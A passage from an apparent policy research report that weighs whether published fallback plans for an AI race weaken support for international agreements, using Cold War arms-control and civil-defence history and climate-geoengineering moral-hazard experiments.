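I find it most plausible that the deployment gave the Soviets a reason to bargain, and that Gorbachev accounts for how much they gave up. Even Woolf says that NATO thought Moscow was unlikely to trade the SS-20 unless it faced a similar threat. A treaty that removed missiles from both sides required each side to have them, or at least firm plans for them. Under another Soviet leader, the stalemate of 1983 might have lasted for years even with the deployment. If there had been no deployment, Gorbachev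 might still have cut the SS-20 force to save money, as he cut the Soviet army on his own initiative in 1988, but a total ban with inspections would have been less likely.

### What separates the fallbacks that helped?

The table treats the two SALT programmes separately, because they ended so differently.

| Fallback | Conditional on failure? | Outcome | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
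| Larger guns and ships, 1936 | Yes, in the treaty | Three powers signed, then raised the limits twice | Japan had already chosen to build |
| More atomic bombs, 1946 | No, until control was working | No agreement | Stalin wanted a bomb regardless |
| Test ban safeguards, 1963 | Only readiness to resume tests | Senate consent | The Senate might have agreed anyway |
| Safeguard missile defence, 1969–72 | Not at first | Mostly traded away | Moscow also wanted limits |
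| Cruise missiles, 1973–79 | Intended as a chip | Mostly kept | They became more useful |
| NATO missiles, 1979–87 | Partly, then fully from 1981 | Walkout, then a ban | Gorbachev |

A stated condition seems to help if the rival can meet it by doing something definite. After Reagan's offer of November 1981, Moscow knew what it had to scrap to stop the NATO missiles. But in 1946, it had to accept a system of international control before America stopped making bombs, and America would have had a large say in when the system was working. An AI fallback that would end a race only once verification was complete would have the same weakness. Lifland's proposal avoids it by having the United States pause before the talks begin. A condition doesn't help if the rival doesn't want what is offered, as with Japan. Nor is a condition always needed, since the United States traded Safeguard without setting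 one at the start.

Some fallbacks are also easier to reverse than others. Inspectors could watch crews destroy a Pershing II missile, but nobody could undo the tests that had shown how to put several warheads on one missile, and it was hard to tell from outside how many a missile carried. For AI, this suggests that a reserve of chips would be easier to trade away than a secret advance in algorithms, because a country can hand over or destroy chips but can't forget how to train a better model.

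A government that uses a weapon as a bargaining chip has to convince its rival that it wants the weapon, yet remain able to give it up. Domestic support helps with the first but makes the second harder. Few people in Congress wanted Safeguard for its own sake, which made it easy to give up, but Woolf thinks the Soviets may have discounted it for the same reason. The cruise missile had more domestic support, so it was harder to give up.

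The Reagan administration defended the MX, a large American missile of the 1980s, to Congress as a bargaining chip. Woolf finds no evidence that the administration planned to cancel the missile, and says the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 did not restrain the MX. Cooper disagrees, saying that START led the United States to cut back production and drop a plan to move the missiles around by rail. The United States agreed to give up the MX altogether in 1993, after the Pentagon had lost much of its interest in the missile.

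A national programme to build more computing power for AI would quickly gain supporters among chip makers, builders and the regions with the data centres, so officials who called it a bargaining chip might be unable to trade it away. A small safety team following Greenblatt's Plan D would have few such supporters. The 1963 safeguards are a closer precedent for fallbacks like *AI 2040*'s protected reserves of computing power. Both are meant partly to persuade people at home that their country won't be helpless if a deal fails.

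### Why five cases can't settle the matter

These cases are famous and well documented, but they may not be typical. Four of the five involve Washington and Moscow, and two involve the cruise missile. The fallbacks can differ in whether they had a stated condition, could be reversed, and had a lobby that depended on them. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives eight possible combinations. Five cases can't cover them all, so several different rules will fit the same history.

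Cooper argues that build-ups came before successful treaties too often to be a coincidence. But the United States was developing or building nuclear weapons for almost the whole Cold War, so a build-up would have come before nearly any treaty or failed negotiation. A fair test would need to include talks that succeeded without a build-up, and there are few of those. It would also have to count delays. Woolf notes that the START talks made no progress while Reagan's defence budgets were rising, and took nine years in all. Gottemoeller, a longtime negotiator, writes in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* that weapons sometimes have to be built before they can be reduced, but she also lists arms build-ups among the reasons that negotiations stop.

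Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one large shock could have changed how the talks of the 1940s ended, so they advise readers to focus more on how people made decisions than on the outcome. The talks over missiles in Europe could also have ended differently. If Konstantin Chernenko, the Soviet leader who died in March 1985, had ruled for another five years, NATO's decision might now be the standard example of a fallback that wrecked the talks.

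## How have rivals read each other's plans for the worst case?

NATO wanted Moscow to notice its missiles in Europe and eventually offered to cancel them. Governments also prepare for disasters without meaning to signal anything to a rival, who may draw conclusions anyway. Civil defence is the closest parallel to a plan for surviving an AI race, because shelters and evacuations are meant to reduce deaths in a war rather than prevent the war.

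### The shelter debate of 1961 and 1962

In May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress for a national programme of shelters against radioactive fallout. The House Committee on Government Operations' *New Civil Defense Program* (1961) sets out his reasoning. Kennedy said that only the power to strike back, not shelters, could deter an attack. But he argued that deterrence relies on leaders calculating rationally, and a war might start through accident or miscalculation. He called shelters insurance "which we could never forgive ourselves for foregoing in the event of catastrophe". People who publish fallback plans for AI make much the same argument.

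The committee divided his opponents into a "futility school" and people who thought shelters might be too effective. Time's *Civil Defense Coffins or Shields* gives examples of both. Seymour Melman, an engineering professor at Columbia, said fallout shelters could not protect people. Others feared "shelter rattling" might provoke the Soviet Union.

These objections are compatible, because a useless shelter could still make people more willing to fight if they believed it worked. Officials encouraged that belief. Kennedy's civil defence director wanted every household to hear that thermonuclear war was survivable, according to American Heritage's *The fallout-shelter craze of 1961*. Time reported that most knowledgeable people thought the government's free booklet on shelters was far too optimistic. An AI safety plan that doesn't work but reassures a company's leaders could likewise make them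 more willing to race.

Defenders such as the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn replied that shelters could save millions of lives. Time magazine agreed, and thought the arguments about provocation and deterrence missed the point. But those arguments matter if shelters change the chance of war. Suppose an attack would kill 100 million Americans without shelters and 70 million with them. Shelters would then reduce expected deaths unless they raised the chance of war by more than 43%, for example from 1% a year to more than 1.43%. Nobody could have detected a change that small, but anyone who thought it likely had a reason to oppose shelters even if they worked.

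### What Moscow said and what it built

In public, Soviet officials agreed with both groups of critics. According to the CIA's *Soviet Reaction to the US Civil Defense Program* (1962), Soviet broadcasters presented the American programme as a sign of aggression and a way to make Americans accept that war was inevitable, and insisted that shelters were useless. The defence minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, called them "coffins and tombs prepared in advance". Khrushchev's wife told American peace marchers that her country wasn't building shelters.

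The Soviet Union had been building shelters for more than a decade. Goure's *The Soviet Civil Defense Program* (1962) describes a month-long trip in 1960 on which he saw shelters in all nine cities he visited. He estimated that Moscow's metro tunnels could hold at least a fifth of the city's population. The historian Edward Geist later studied Soviet archives, and the abstract in *My Article on Soviet Civil Defense* (2012) reports that the shelters were numerous and expensive but could not have protected the population from an all-out American attack.

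Soviet complaints are poor evidence of what Soviet leaders believed. The Soviet government called American shelters aggressive while building its own, and any government has a reason to complain about a rival's preparations, whether or not they frighten it. The CIA suspected that Moscow wanted the American programme to fail because a more vulnerable United States would bargain from a weaker position and be somewhat less likely to attack. That explanation partly supports the critics, because it implies that good shelters would make an American attack a little more likely.

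The two governments' actions are more informative, but they don't settle the matter. *Soviet Civil Defense Revisited, 1966-1969* (Goure, 1969) dates an upgrade of the Soviet programme to 1961, the year of Kennedy's speech. The upgrade could have been a response to the speech, but the Berlin crisis that year also gave both sides a reason to prepare. Soviet leaders were also arguing about whether civil defence was worthwhile. *The resolution of the Soviet controversy over civil defense* (Goure, 1962) dates the end of that dispute to May 1962.

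In early 1962, Kennedy asked for another $700 million, but opponents in Congress blocked large-scale funding and public enthusiasm soon collapsed. In the *Conclusion* to his history of both programmes, Geist (2019) attributes their shortcomings mainly to domestic politics, not to strategy or cost. If he is right, the two governments paid less attention to each other's shelters than their speeches suggest.

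### Shelters as proof of a will to fight

In the 1970s, some American analysts thought Soviet civil defence showed that Moscow was willing to fight a nuclear war and perhaps expected to win it. *The Soviet Civil Defense Shelter Program* cites Soviet authorities who said that protecting essential people and industry was necessary for victory. In a 1983 essay, Weinstein describes the related fear that civil defence would let Moscow blackmail the United States, since a country that expects to lose fewer people can threaten war more believably. Missile defence, which the two countries had limited by treaty in 1972, raised a similar worry.

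But an army that plans to win a war if one starts isn't necessarily willing to start it. Much also depended on whether Soviet leaders thought their shelters would work. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, acknowledged that outsiders didn't know whether they did.

Some Americans wanted to match the Soviet civil defense effort, which the CIA thought would cost about $3 billion a year. Blanchard (1985), in *American Civil Defense 1945*, reports that the United States was spending about $170 million, less than 6% of that. Alarm about Soviet shelters prompted debate among Americans, but it didn't lead their government to build a comparable system.

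American planners had meanwhile turned to "crisis relocation", or moving people out of the cities before an attack. This could be a more dangerous signal than a shelter, which can stand empty for years without suggesting that war is close. An evacuation has to begin during a crisis, and it leaves the evacuating country better prepared to strike first. Soviet plans posed the same problem, because they relied on evacuating most city residents after several days' warning.

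When President Reagan asked for more civil defence money in the early 1980s, opponents attacked the request as a "warfighting strategy". His administration then introduced a system that covered peacetime disasters as well as nuclear attack. Blanchard says this was a response to those criticisms, so in this case a worst-case plan did lead a government to change its behaviour, though the pressure came from Americans rather than from Moscow.

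Soviet intelligence treated civil defence as a possible warning of war. In the early 1980s, the KGB and its allies were developing Project RYaN, a system for detecting preparations for a nuclear attack. Miles explains in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the proposed signs included inspections of fallout shelters, large blood drives and museums closing to move their collections to safety. These were mostly sudden changes. The KGB would have learned very little from a shelter that had been there since 1962, though a rush to inspect it might have worried them.

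### How alarmed was Moscow in November 1983?

The best-known test of Soviet fears came with a NATO exercise called Able Archer 83. Each year, NATO staff rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany, and NATO struck Eastern European cities with nuclear weapons before launching an all-out attack. The exercise took place two months after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and just before the new American missiles arrived in Europe.

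Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advised the White House, concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, published the board's report and summarised its evidence:

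- Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier exercises.
- Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.
- The Soviet military suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

Using Warsaw Pact archives, Miles reaches the opposite conclusion. East German officers knew the exercise's script beforehand and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. The Soviet military monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed it would recognise a real order to fire. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, discussed domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise. Project RYaN, which is said to have raised the alarm, was still a research project, and its designers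 did not finish the list of warning signs until 1986.

Miles also points out that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear weapons. Leaders who feared a disguised attack would hardly have relaxed then. But a memorandum by Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, casts some doubt on that end date. The State Department published it in an *Editorial Note* after Miles's article appeared. Perroots cited an intelligence report on Soviet air units in Poland whose title gave the dates 2 to 11 November. If those are the dates of the alert, these units stayed ready throughout the nuclear phase.

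The alert seems to have been more than routine. The same report said that it "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The Soviet command ordered fighter-bomber regiments in East Germany to arm one squadron each and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. Perroots estimated that this could have involved at least 108 aircraft.

The two bodies of evidence don't necessarily conflict. Air commanders could have taken serious precautions against a small risk while the political leaders gave the exercise little thought. Miles has good evidence about the leaders, although the most important Russian files remain closed. The advisory board had good evidence about the aircraft, but it had to guess at the reasons for the alert. The State Department's historians concluded that Soviet motives remain unclear.

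The danger also depended on how the Americans responded. Perroots saw the first signs of the alert and advised his commander not to raise the readiness of American forces. He later wrote that he was uncertain what advice he would have given if he had known then what he learned afterwards. A better-informed general might have responded to the Soviet precautions with precautions of his own, which would have given Soviet commanders more reason to worry.

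Some evidence suggests that Soviet leaders worried more about American weapons programmes than about the rehearsal. In January 1984 Jack Matlock, the White House's Soviet specialist, wrote that they were not very nervous about an immediate clash but were very nervous about the military balance in five to ten years. Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union in 1983, had told an East German colleague in 1981 that America "is preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war".

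Accounts also differ on whether the scare changed American policy. A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that Washington ought to tell the Soviets nobody intended to attack them, and he gave a conciliatory speech in January. But Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, said in 1988 that Reagan had long planned to build up American strength first and negotiate later. McFarlane thought neither the war scare nor Gordievsky's reports caused the change.

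### The leaked list of 2002

On 9 March 2002, the Los Angeles Times reported on the classified part of the Nuclear Posture Review, a Pentagon study of nuclear policy. According to the Acronym Institute's *Article and Statements on US Nuclear-Use Policy, March 9*, the newspaper described contingency plans for using nuclear weapons against Russia, China, Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Syria. The possible triggers included a North Korean attack on South Korea and a military confrontation with China over Taiwan.

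China said it was "deeply shocked". The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear plan changes calculus of deterrence* reports that Russia and China demanded explanations, although American officials had briefed Russian leaders on the review in January. The briefing may have left out the list, or Russian leaders may have already known about it but felt they had to object once their public knew too.

The list was also less new than it looked. An official who worked on the previous review, in 1994, told the Arms Control Association that that review had also discussed nuclear contingencies involving North Korea and China. According to NTI's *Nuclear Posture Review*, some people reacted to the leak with fear that the United States was moving closer to pre-emptive nuclear strikes, while others saw little change from Clinton's policy.

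By early 2003, however, the military's strategic nuclear plan had expanded from covering only Russia and China to covering all seven countries, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *White House Guidance Led to New Nuclear Strike Plans Against Proliferators*. A foreign official would have been right to take the leaked pages seriously, even though contingency plans don't show that a government wants to use them.

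Critics warned that threatening countries without nuclear weapons would encourage them to acquire some. North Korea and Libya were both on the list, and both had started their weapons programmes before the leak. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, but Libya said in December 2003 that it was giving up its programmes. Both probably learned far more about American intentions from the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 than they could from a Pentagon document. The leak caused a diplomatic row, but it is hard to find a weapons decision that depended on it.

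### Timetables in July 1914

The war plans of 1914 did far more harm, and mostly for a different reason. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once, so its generals planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before the slower Russian army was ready. Once Russia began to mobilise to support Serbia against Austria-Hungary, every day of talks shortened Germany's head start. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. The next day Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop, and on 1 August it declared war.

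The plans also left out smaller steps. Russian generals told the tsar that mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone would disrupt any later mobilisation against Germany. On 1 August the kaiser briefly thought France might stay out, and asked to send the whole army east. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, replied that nobody could improvise the movement of so many men. Most armies could mobilise and wait at the border, but the German plan required troops to attack the Belgian city of Liège within days.

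Mobilisation did act as a signal, and it frightened people. But the most dangerous part of the German plan, the attack on Liège, was secret, so foreign governments could hardly have reacted to it. Even the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, seems to have learned of it only on 31 July. If Russian leaders had understood how quickly German mobilisation would lead to an invasion, they might have waited longer before mobilising, so publishing the plan could have made war less likely.

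The historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed railway timetables for the First World War. Other historians reply that the leaders knew general mobilisation would probably lead to war and ordered it anyway, and that some German generals preferred to fight before Russia grew stronger. The plans may not have caused the war by themselves, but they made delay risky, so even leaders who wanted to negotiate had very little time.

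### What made a plan alarming?

Visible preparations seem to have caused the most concern when they were sudden or gave a rival something new to fear. Shelters that took years to build mainly gave both sides material for speeches. The 1983 aircraft alert was a response to NATO's annual exercise, but that year's had new features and coincided with the arrival of new missiles.

A fallback plan for AI could involve a step as sudden and visible as an evacuation. If the US government took over its leading AI companies and moved all their computing power to one project, Beijing might see this as an attempt to win the race, even if Washington only wanted to be ready in case talks failed.

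Keeping a plan secret can delay the reaction, but the plan may then leak, as it did in 2002, when foreign governments learned of the list from a newspaper and American officials had to explain it afterwards. The Russian briefing suggests that explaining a secret plan privately in advance may not prevent a public row.

A plan that is hard to stop can be dangerous even if nobody has read it. A fallback plan for AI would resemble the war plans of 1914 if it required a country to resume racing within days of a suspected breach, or if the country expected to lose everything by waiting for inspectors. The very fast intelligence explosion that Forethought fears after a deal collapses would create pressure to move that quickly. A reserve of chips that takes weeks to bring into use would give negotiators more time, but only if the other side couldn't win during those weeks.

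## Does hearing about a fallback weaken support for the first choice?

Fallback plans also reach people at home who might otherwise push for an agreement, such as voters, officials, funders and researchers. If the critics are right, people who read such a plan will think an agreement is less likely or less necessary, and so do less to bring it about. Experimenters can test this by showing a fallback plan to some people and not to others. Nobody seems to have done this for AI, but climate researchers have done it many times.

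In climate policy, the first choice is mitigation, or cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Countries can also adapt to a warmer world, remove carbon dioxide from the air, or reflect some sunlight away from the Earth (solar geoengineering). *Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024) reports that many experts worry that even talking about geoengineering will make people think a cheap solution can replace emission cuts. Researchers call this moral hazard, a term from insurance, because someone with fire insurance may take fewer precautions against fire.

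### Adaptation and carbon removal

Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, gave people a news article about an irrigation technology. Depending on the version, the article said the technology improved efficiency, reduced emissions or protected farms from drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority and were more willing to subsidise the technology than those who read the other versions. A second experiment did not reproduce this result. Neither experiment produced evidence that discussing adaptation reduces support for cutting emissions.

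In 2017, Victoria Campbell-Arvai and three colleagues surveyed 984 American adults and reached a more worrying conclusion about carbon removal. People who read about machines that take carbon dioxide from the air saw climate change as less threatening, and people who felt less threatened gave less support to policies for cutting emissions. A general description of carbon removal had the same effect. Reading about reforestation did not, and it increased support for those policies among conservatives. Kimberly Wolske, one of the researchers, suggested to EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, that technological fixes may lead people to think they can keep burning fossil fuels and remove the carbon later.

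However, this was an indirect effect, which is harder to establish than a simple difference between groups. The researchers could randomly assign what people read, but not how threatened they felt. People who feel less threatened may oppose climate policy for other reasons, such as disliking regulation. In some cases, reading about carbon removal also increased support in other ways, which offset part of the loss.

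The same four researchers later ran two more experiments, this time also testing the effect of reading about heat waves, floods and other dangers of climate change. Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022) reports that the moral hazard effects were very small or absent. Sol Hart, one of the four, concluded that people who communicate with the public needn't worry much about mentioning carbon removal.

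### Solar geoengineering

The best-known form of solar geoengineering would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. It could cool the planet quickly, but it might disrupt rainfall and would not remove the carbon dioxide that causes the warming. Like an AI fallback, it is a risky way to limit the damage if the first choice fails or comes too late.

Merk (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, measured real spending. Each participant in Germany received €10 and could spend any of it on carbon offsets at €1 each and keep the rest. People who had read only basic climate information bought an average of 4.00 offsets, and those who had also read about spraying particles bought 4.59. A third group read extra information about future warming, to check whether a longer text alone changed behaviour,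 and bought 4.22.

These differences could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for people's attitudes and backgrounds, Merk found that the geoengineering text raised purchases by about 0.8 offsets, which was statistically significant. But the analysis left out 604 of the 1,262 people who finished the experiment, mostly because they took less than 12 minutes. There may have been good reasons to exclude them, but excluding so many makes the result less certain.

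In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) asked 1,571 Americans how they would vote on a carbon tax that would cost the average person $10 a month. Support was 68.7% among those who had read about geoengineering and 65.5% among those who had not. This difference, too, became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

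In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) point out that both adjustments include answers people gave after reading about geoengineering, which the text may have influenced. Suppose the text makes some indifferent people feel morally obliged to help. If analysts then compare only people who feel equally obliged, the geoengineering group includes these formerly indifferent people and the other group does not, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the text.

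Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, designed an experiment to avoid several weaknesses of the earlier work. Their 2,284 American participants also read about abortion and gene editing, so they did not know the study was about climate. Some read about geoengineering, some about ordinary ways of cutting emissions, and some about racism instead of climate. They could then give money they had earned in the experiment to a climate charity, or click a link to a real climate petition.

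The table compares people who read about geoengineering with those who did not. In Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, the comparison group read nothing about climate. None of these differences is statistically significant.

| Experiment | Outcome | Without geoengineering text | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merk | Offsets bought, out of 10 | 4.00 | 4.59 |
| Cherry and colleagues | Would vote for the carbon tax | 65.5% | 68.7% |
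| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo | Gave to the climate charity | 14.8% | 15.4% |
| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo | Clicked on the climate petition | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo | Support for a carbon tax, from 1 to 5 | 3.80 | 3.71 |

In a further test, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo concluded that any change in petition clicks was smaller than six percentage points. That rules out a collapse in support, but their estimate is still compatible with a fall of nearly four points, or about a quarter of all clicks. In the report's earlier calculation, losing about a quarter of Plan A's chance was enough to cancel a small improvement in Plan D. Petition clicks are very different from treaties, but an effect too small for a large experiment to detect can still matter if the stakes are high enough.

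### A warning or a reassurance?

Antoan and colleagues found that people could change their minds about geoengineering without changing their support for climate policy. They surveyed 2,509 Americans in April 2024 and randomly assigned them to read about geoengineering, about cutting emissions, about both, or about neither. Support for eight policies, including a carbon tax and clean energy subsidies, was similar in all four groups.

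But those who read about geoengineering became more likely to think that a failure to cut emissions would force people to use unproven and harmful technologies. The shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. They also became less confident that technology could solve the problem without large emission cuts. Reading about geoengineering seems to have served mostly as a warning that the situation must be bad if scientists are seriously considering spraying sulphur into the sky.

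Much of the conflict between the results may come from which fallback people heard about. Carbon removal can sound like a way to undo the damage, so it might make people feel safer, while geoengineering sounds dangerous and might make them want to avoid needing it. In Merk's experiment, 42% of those who read about geoengineering said they were more alarmed about climate change afterwards, and 3% said they were less alarmed.

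The effect also depends on how the fallback is described. According to Antoan and colleagues, Kaitlin Raimi and her co-authors found in 2019 that a very optimistic account of geoengineering, which suggested that people "wouldn't have to do much more", could reduce support for cutting emissions, while a more moderate account did not. Similarly, in a Facebook experiment with about 340,000 people, information about geoengineering or carbon removal had little effect on support for an environmental charity unless the messages or messengers were extreme.

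AI fallback plans also vary in how reassuring they are. Greenblatt's Plan D comes with a 45% risk of takeover, and *AI 2040* calls its version "atrocious". A reader could reasonably take either as a reason to want an agreement. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* has a more reassuring title. The climate evidence suggests that a plan presented as a way to make a race safe is more likely to weaken support for an agreement than one presented with a warning about how badly the race might go.

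It may also help to present the first choice alongside the fallback. Antoan and colleagues asked participants whether humanity could limit future warming by cutting emissions now. Of all the questions in these experiments, this came closest to measuring perceived feasibility. People who read only about geoengineering agreed slightly less than those who read nothing extra, while people who read about both geoengineering and emissions cuts agreed slightly more. The difference between the two groups that read something was statistically significant. This favours publishing a ladder of plans that begins with an agreement, as Greenblatt did, over publishing Plan D by itself.

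### Leaders who expect others to slacken

Even if a fallback doesn't reduce people's efforts, a leader may withhold it because they expect it to. Andrews and colleagues tested this in a game with groups of five. Four "citizens" each had 100 tokens, worth a cent apiece, and would lose them in a disaster unless they contributed a total of 160. The fifth player, the "policymaker", could use a form of geoengineering that might prevent the disaster without any contributions. Only the policymaker knew the exact chance that it would work, which ranged from 10% to 90%.

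Citizens contributed the same amount whether or not the policymaker used geoengineering, but policymakers seem to have feared that using it would make citizens contribute less. Geoengineering cost nothing to use and had no side effects, yet only 39% of policymakers used it when it had a 10% chance of working, compared with 99% when it had a 90% chance.

The policymakers' caution would have made sense if citizens had cut back their contributions even a little. Suppose citizens have a 50% chance of contributing enough without a fallback. Adding a fallback with a 10% chance of working raises the group's chance of survival to 55% if nobody cuts back. But if it lowers the citizens' own chance of success below about 44%, the group is better off without it. A fallback that works 90% of the time is worth using however much citizens cut back.

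In a second experiment, Andrews and colleagues withheld the possible success rates from some citizens to see whether vaguer information would make them too hopeful. They also compared both groups with people who played a version that didn't mention geoengineering. Citizens gave about 50 tokens each in every version, though slightly fewer when the instructions mentioned geoengineering.

Leaders in this game who wrongly expect a fallback to undermine the first choice may give up protection unnecessarily. AI safety researchers could make the same mistake if they hid useful work to protect negotiations that it would not have harmed. Critics of fallback plans worry about the opposite mistake. But the game differs from an AI race because the citizens knew exactly how much the group needed and could lose at most a dollar. Nobody in the game could profit from a disaster either, although a company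 may profit from a race.

In the newest experiment of this kind, Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) varied how effective geoengineering was and how certain its effects were. Cooperation on cutting emissions generally rose when geoengineering was available, so this experiment also gave little support to the critics.

### Do backup plans reduce effort?

Research on personal goals gives the critics more support. In *How Backup Plans Can Harm Goal Pursuit* (2016), Jihae Shin and Katherine Milkman asked people to unscramble sentences and promised a reward, such as a free snack, to those who did well. Participants who first thought about other ways to get free food if they failed did worse on the task than those who hadn't made a backup plan, apparently because they cared less about succeeding.

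Failure seemed less bad to the participants because they had another way to get what they wanted. They had no reason to think the task had become harder, so this effect differs from losing hope. It is closer to the earlier stag hunt, where a fallback made a mutual race less bad. Somebody who works on both an agreement and a fallback might similarly lose some motivation to pursue the agreement.

In the experiment, however, the fallback was another free snack, which is a perfect substitute for the first, while a dangerous race is a very poor substitute for an agreement. The participants also had both plans in mind, so the result may not apply to a diplomat who has never read Plan D.

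### What people expect of each other

These experiments mostly concern what people want or how hard they try. But a government that wants an agreement may still race if it expects its rival to race, so experiments on expectations bear more directly on the critics' argument.

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had people play a prisoner's dilemma for money, calling it the Community Game for some players and the Wall Street Game for others. The rules and payoffs were identical, but about two-thirds of players cooperated on the first move of the Community Game and only about a third in the Wall Street Game. The players' reputations among people who knew them did not predict whether they would cooperate.

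The name could have changed what players wanted or what they expected from the other player. Tore Ellingsen and three colleagues tested this in *Social Framing Effects* (2012), using the names Community Game and Stock Market Game. They again found more cooperation in the Community Game when both players chose at the same time. But the difference disappeared when the players moved in turn, and when only one of them had a choice. If the name had worked by making people feel more generous, it should have raised cooperation in those versions too. The researchers concluded that the name mainly changed what people expected others to do.

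This is some of the best experimental support for the critics, because it shows that a few words can change cooperation by changing expectations. In the report's first stag hunt, a fall in confidence from two-thirds to one-third is enough to make a player switch from restraint to racing. A similar change could therefore matter a great deal between governments, at least if both see the same label and know little else about each other.

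Governments usually know much more about each other than two strangers in a laboratory, so a label should influence them less. People have also been calling AI development a race for years, and a fallback plan adds little to that. If labels matter, the phrase "AI race" in speeches and headlines has probably done more damage than the details of Plan D.

Other players' actions affect cooperation too. In another game that Andrews and colleagues describe, 479 Americans played in groups of four that needed contributions to prevent a disaster. In some groups, one player chose first and the others could respond. When this leader contributed nothing, 29% of followers also contributed nothing, compared with 12% when the leader contributed. Followers were therefore more likely to contribute when the leader did, though most contributed either way. This is mildly encouraging for a unilateral pause, but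 the game had no equivalent to the risk that a company that pauses could lose the race to one that doesn't.

An unclear goal can harm cooperation more than a bad example does. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg gave each group of ten people 200 tokens that they could contribute to prevent a loss. When players knew that the group needed 150 tokens, eight of the ten groups contributed enough. When they knew only that it needed between 100 and 200, average contributions fell by half, and nine of the ten groups contributed less than 100. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce contributions.

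In a later experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the uncertainty about the threshold. Players still cooperated when they knew it was between 145 and 155 tokens, but with wider ranges almost every group failed. For AI, this suggests that disagreement about what an agreement must do could be a bigger obstacle than having a fallback. Supporters of a deal don't agree on whether it should freeze chips, software or all frontier development, so someone who wants to help may not know what to support.

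A fallback could still reduce cooperation if it made disaster seem unlikely. In a game devised by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, players who faced a 90% chance of losing their money if the group contributed too little gave their fair share about 60% of the time. Players who faced a 50% chance started at about the same level, but later gave their fair share only about 30% of the time. As some players gave less, others stopped trying. If a fallback cut the perceived danger of a race by that much, support for an agreement might weaken in the same way, which would be a fairly sensible response to the lower perceived danger.

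### Can people learn that others are willing?

People are often wrong about how much others support climate action. Peter Andre and three other economists surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (2024). In the survey, 69% of people said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would. People underestimated this share in every country surveyed.

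The gap matters because people who think others won't help may decide that their own efforts are pointless. In a separate experiment with American adults, the same economists told some participants how many others tried to fight climate change and how many thought people should. These participants then gave more to a climate charity and supported climate policies more strongly. The effect was strongest among people who doubted that climate change was real or dangerous. Correcting a mistaken belief can therefore change what people do, at least when they have money to give away and are offered a charity to give it to.

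Something similar could happen with AI. If Americans underestimate how many other Americans would support a mutual pause, a good poll might make an agreement seem more feasible. Learning whether each country misjudges support in the other would be even more useful. But ordinary people in China have much less influence over their government than American voters have over theirs, so high public support in China might not reassure an American official.

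This method also works only if the pessimists are wrong. If Beijing really intends to race, accurate information will make Washington less willing to hold back. A fallback plan that correctly describes the odds as poor may be discouraging, but it isn't a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense.

### Has anyone tested an AI fallback?

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports an early experiment on messages about an AI race. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Some read one of three messages about competition with China, which emphasised national advantage, the danger of war or the two peoples' common humanity. Respondents then rated their agreement with investing more in military AI and with cooperating with China to avoid an arms race. On average, they leaned towards agreeing with both.

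That combination suggests that many people see no contradiction between preparing for a race and trying to prevent one. But the survey took place more than four years before ChatGPT came out, and participants had probably thought little about these issues. None of them read a plan for what to do if cooperation failed, and Zhang and Dafoe did not measure how such a plan would change how likely people thought an agreement was.

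No published experiment, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have tested whether reading an AI fallback plan makes an agreement seem less feasible. The climate results suggest that the average effect on the public would be small and could go in either direction. They are weaker evidence about feasibility, because people can cut some of their own emissions whatever others do, but an AI agreement needs at least two parties. They are even weaker evidence about officials. Merk warned that politicians and interest groups might cut back on mitigation even if ordinary people did not.

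### An experiment that could settle part of the question

A useful experiment would separate the parts of a document like Greenblatt's that could discourage people. All participants would read the same short account of AI risk. Researchers would then randomly decide whether each person also read:

- a plan for an agreement
- a fallback plan
- a forecast that gave an agreement a 5% chance

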